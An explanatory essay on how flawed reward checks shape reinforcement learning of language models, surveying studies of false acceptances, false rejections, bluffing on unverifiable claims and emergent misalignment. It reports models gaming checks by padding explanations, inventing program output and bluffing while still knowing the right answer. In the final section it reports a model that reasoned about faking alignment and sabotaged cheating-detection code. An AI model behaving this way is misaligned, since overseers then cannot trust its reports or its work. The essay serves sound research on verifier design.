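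Experiments suggest that training can tolerate some errors in the check. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. When they reversed 20% of groups, the average score was within one point of the score without errors, although the data are also compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. The model learns the opposite of the right lesson from a reversed group, but at this rate correct groups outnumber reversed ones 80 to 20, which leaves 60% of the original training signal on average. Performance dropped substantially when they reversed 40% of groups.

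The tolerance was lower when the errors affected individual answers or tests instead of whole groups. A 10% error rate then lowered performance by about three to five points, though this estimate comes from only one or two runs of each kind. Real training also has a limited budget, so learning more slowly can mean finishing with a worse model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checks and found that random errors often lowered the final score as well as slowing learning.

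Random errors do limited damage because a model can't learn to cause them. In the example with the shortcut, the check's errors favour one approach. At the start, the check accepts every correct program and about 20% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.8. After ten rounds J is still positive, but correctness has fallen from 54% to 8%. Rad and colleagues' result doesn't apply here because it assumes that the check's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and in this example they also depend on how the model produced it.

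### False rejections

When a check wrongly rejects correct answers in a predictable pattern, a model can learn to avoid the rejections. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with long decimals and had the check reject every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The other added repetitive English words to its answers, which made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a perfect check.

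False rejections are common because a program that compares answers with a key may not treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit from *TinyV* (2025) in which 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. If a check rejects every answer to a question, including the right ones, the model can't learn from that question.

Training a model against tests that reject correct solutions can do it lasting harm. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added programming problems with unreliable tests, some of which rejected the official solution. The model's performance levelled off lower than it did without those problems. The researchers suspect that the model abandoned good algorithms because the faulty tests rejected them, and so couldn't solve new problems that needed those algorithms.

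Studies also disagree about which kind of random error is worse. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' model did slightly worse when most errors were false acceptances. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes another study that found false rejections more damaging on school mathematics. The difference is clearer for errors that follow a pattern, because a false rejection can keep the model from finding a good method, while a false acceptance can reward a bad method more than any good one.

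### False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues also had the check accept any answer that contained a particular word. With a perfect check, the model eventually got 85.6% of the sums right. When the word was "Certainly", it learned to open its answers politely, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write what looked like a computer program and then make up the program's output. For example, it gave −33.054 as the answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637.

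The damage depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was before training and whether it usually accompanied right answers. The check's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. In one test, the check accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that could pass but led to worse results, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

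Language models are risky judges for this reason. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges approved answers consisting of a single colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". In one training run, 94% of a model's answers ended up as just that phrase. With another judge, five out of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so luck partly determines whether a model finds the weakness. Nearly all the training studies in the review used Qwen models, and few used large ones, so these figures may not carry over to the most capable systems.

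Some false acceptances that follow a pattern seem to do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a small model for writing short programs, one using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about a hundred stricter tests. Zhang preregistered the main predictions and how large an effect would count as harmful.

The model with the weaker tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, which Zhang scored with the stricter tests, it did only 0.20 points worse than the other model, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. Yet the weaker tests had often rewarded bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strict ones, and 47.6% were really wrong. (In the other cases the fault lay elsewhere, for example in the strict tests.)

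The wrong programs were mostly real attempts to solve the problem that contained bugs, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. The share of rewarded programs that failed the strict tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. A buggy program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so the reward did not favour bugs, and it would not favour a shortcut that passed exactly as often as a real solution. This might change with a larger model or longer training, if the model found a wrong approach that passed more reliably than solving the problem.

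### When the model improves and the check doesn't

A check's error rate can also change because the model gets better. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger player. Irving used to be a good amateur, and he found that playing too many much weaker opponents made his own game worse in the same way.

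The fault here is that the weak opponent doesn't punish bad moves, even though the computer scores every game correctly. Each unpunished move is in effect a false acceptance. AlphaZero avoided this by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. An overseer might similarly train the judge along with the system, but the two could drift into error together. The rules of Go decide every game however strong the players become, whereas for most other work the overseer has nothing as reliable to correct the judge and the system.

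### Experiments with an exact check in reserve

Usually nobody knows how far a check's results are from the truth. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where they could calculate this. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action by an AI agent, based on ten features such as the tool it wants to use. A language model explains each decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered in each one.

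They trained the model with seven imperfect checks, one at a time, while the exact check scored every answer without influencing the training. The model's true score before this training was 0.73. Where the table gives a range, they ran the training twice.

| Check used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact check, for comparison | 0.84–0.91 |
| Are the named features enough to settle the decision? | 0.64–0.67 |
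| Did the explanation include the features that mattered? | 0.69 |
| Did it state the right decision? | 0.71 |
| Exact check with random errors on 15% of features | 0.65–0.68 |
| Exact check that treats similar features as the same | 0.81–0.84 |
| Exact check for an outdated set of rules | 0.84–0.88 |
| Language model as judge | 0.87 |

In one run, the check that tested only whether the named features were enough gave the final model a score of 0.94, when its true score was 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, which this check didn't penalize. If an explanation names eight features and only three matter, the check can give it a perfect score. The true score, which does penalize irrelevant features, would be about 0.55.

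The check that looked only at the decision failed differently. The model almost always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its answers got the same score and it learned nothing.

The outdated rules often produced the wrong score but did little harm, because training depends on which answers score higher than others, and this check still ranked most explanations correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training with a check, how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tends to score too high overall. In their experiments, checks that scored too high did more damage than checks that made similar ranking mistakes but scored too low.

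Ten repeats of the experiment used different hardware, a second model and other variations. The check that rewarded padding lowered the true score in all ten, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the difference. The type of failure therefore looks more predictable than its size.

### Paying for answers that nobody can confirm

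Sometimes a check works perfectly but can confirm only one of two possible answers. If a model says that a program has a bug, it can give an input on which the program fails, and a computer can confirm the failure. But no number of tests can prove that a program is correct.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward that gives a model r for finding an input that makes a program fail and b for an unchecked claim that the program is correct. When the program has a bug, saying "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a failing input earns r with probability p, the chance that the model finds one. The bluff therefore earns more on average whenever b is greater than pr. If the model finds a failing input 70% of the time, r must be more than about 1.43 times b for honesty to earn more.

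Tests of this rule covered programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When pr was greater than b, no run ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. Some runs slightly below that threshold also recovered, because the model got better at proving its honest answers before it stopped giving them.

To confirm that this was the reason, they replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, as often as the original model's proofs would have passed. The average reward was the same at first, but better proofs no longer increased it. On the logic puzzles, with pr at 95% of b, all four models trained with the real check recovered and were giving the honest answer 68–85% of the time at the end, while all four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. Comparing only the average rewards at the start would not have predicted this difference.

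Rewarding honest answers too heavily also caused errors. When pr was three times b, two programming models learned to report bugs so readily that they called only about half of the correct programs "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model is better at finding proofs.

Models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles still represented the right answers internally. Given one puzzle of each type, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before this training could still tell them apart 92–99% of the time, even for models that now gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle. Like the shopping assistant, these models had mostly stopped reporting information they still had. An overseer might therefore learn more by examining a model's internal activity than by reading its answers. But if developers rewarded the model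 for satisfying the classifier, the classifier would become another imperfect check for the model to exploit.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats on programming tests mainly wastes its users' time, but the problem is more serious if it also learns to be dishonest elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found evidence that this can happen. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it in programming environments that were vulnerable to these tricks and that Anthropic had used to train real models.

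As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks.

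Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks reduced the other misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model cheated just as much. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act as a dishonest system would, while one that has permission learns only how to pass the tests. If so, the buggy programs in Zhang's experiment probably pose less of this danger because they were failed attempts at the task, though Zhang didn't test this. Giving permission doesn't improve the check, however, and the model's programs still didn't do what users would want.
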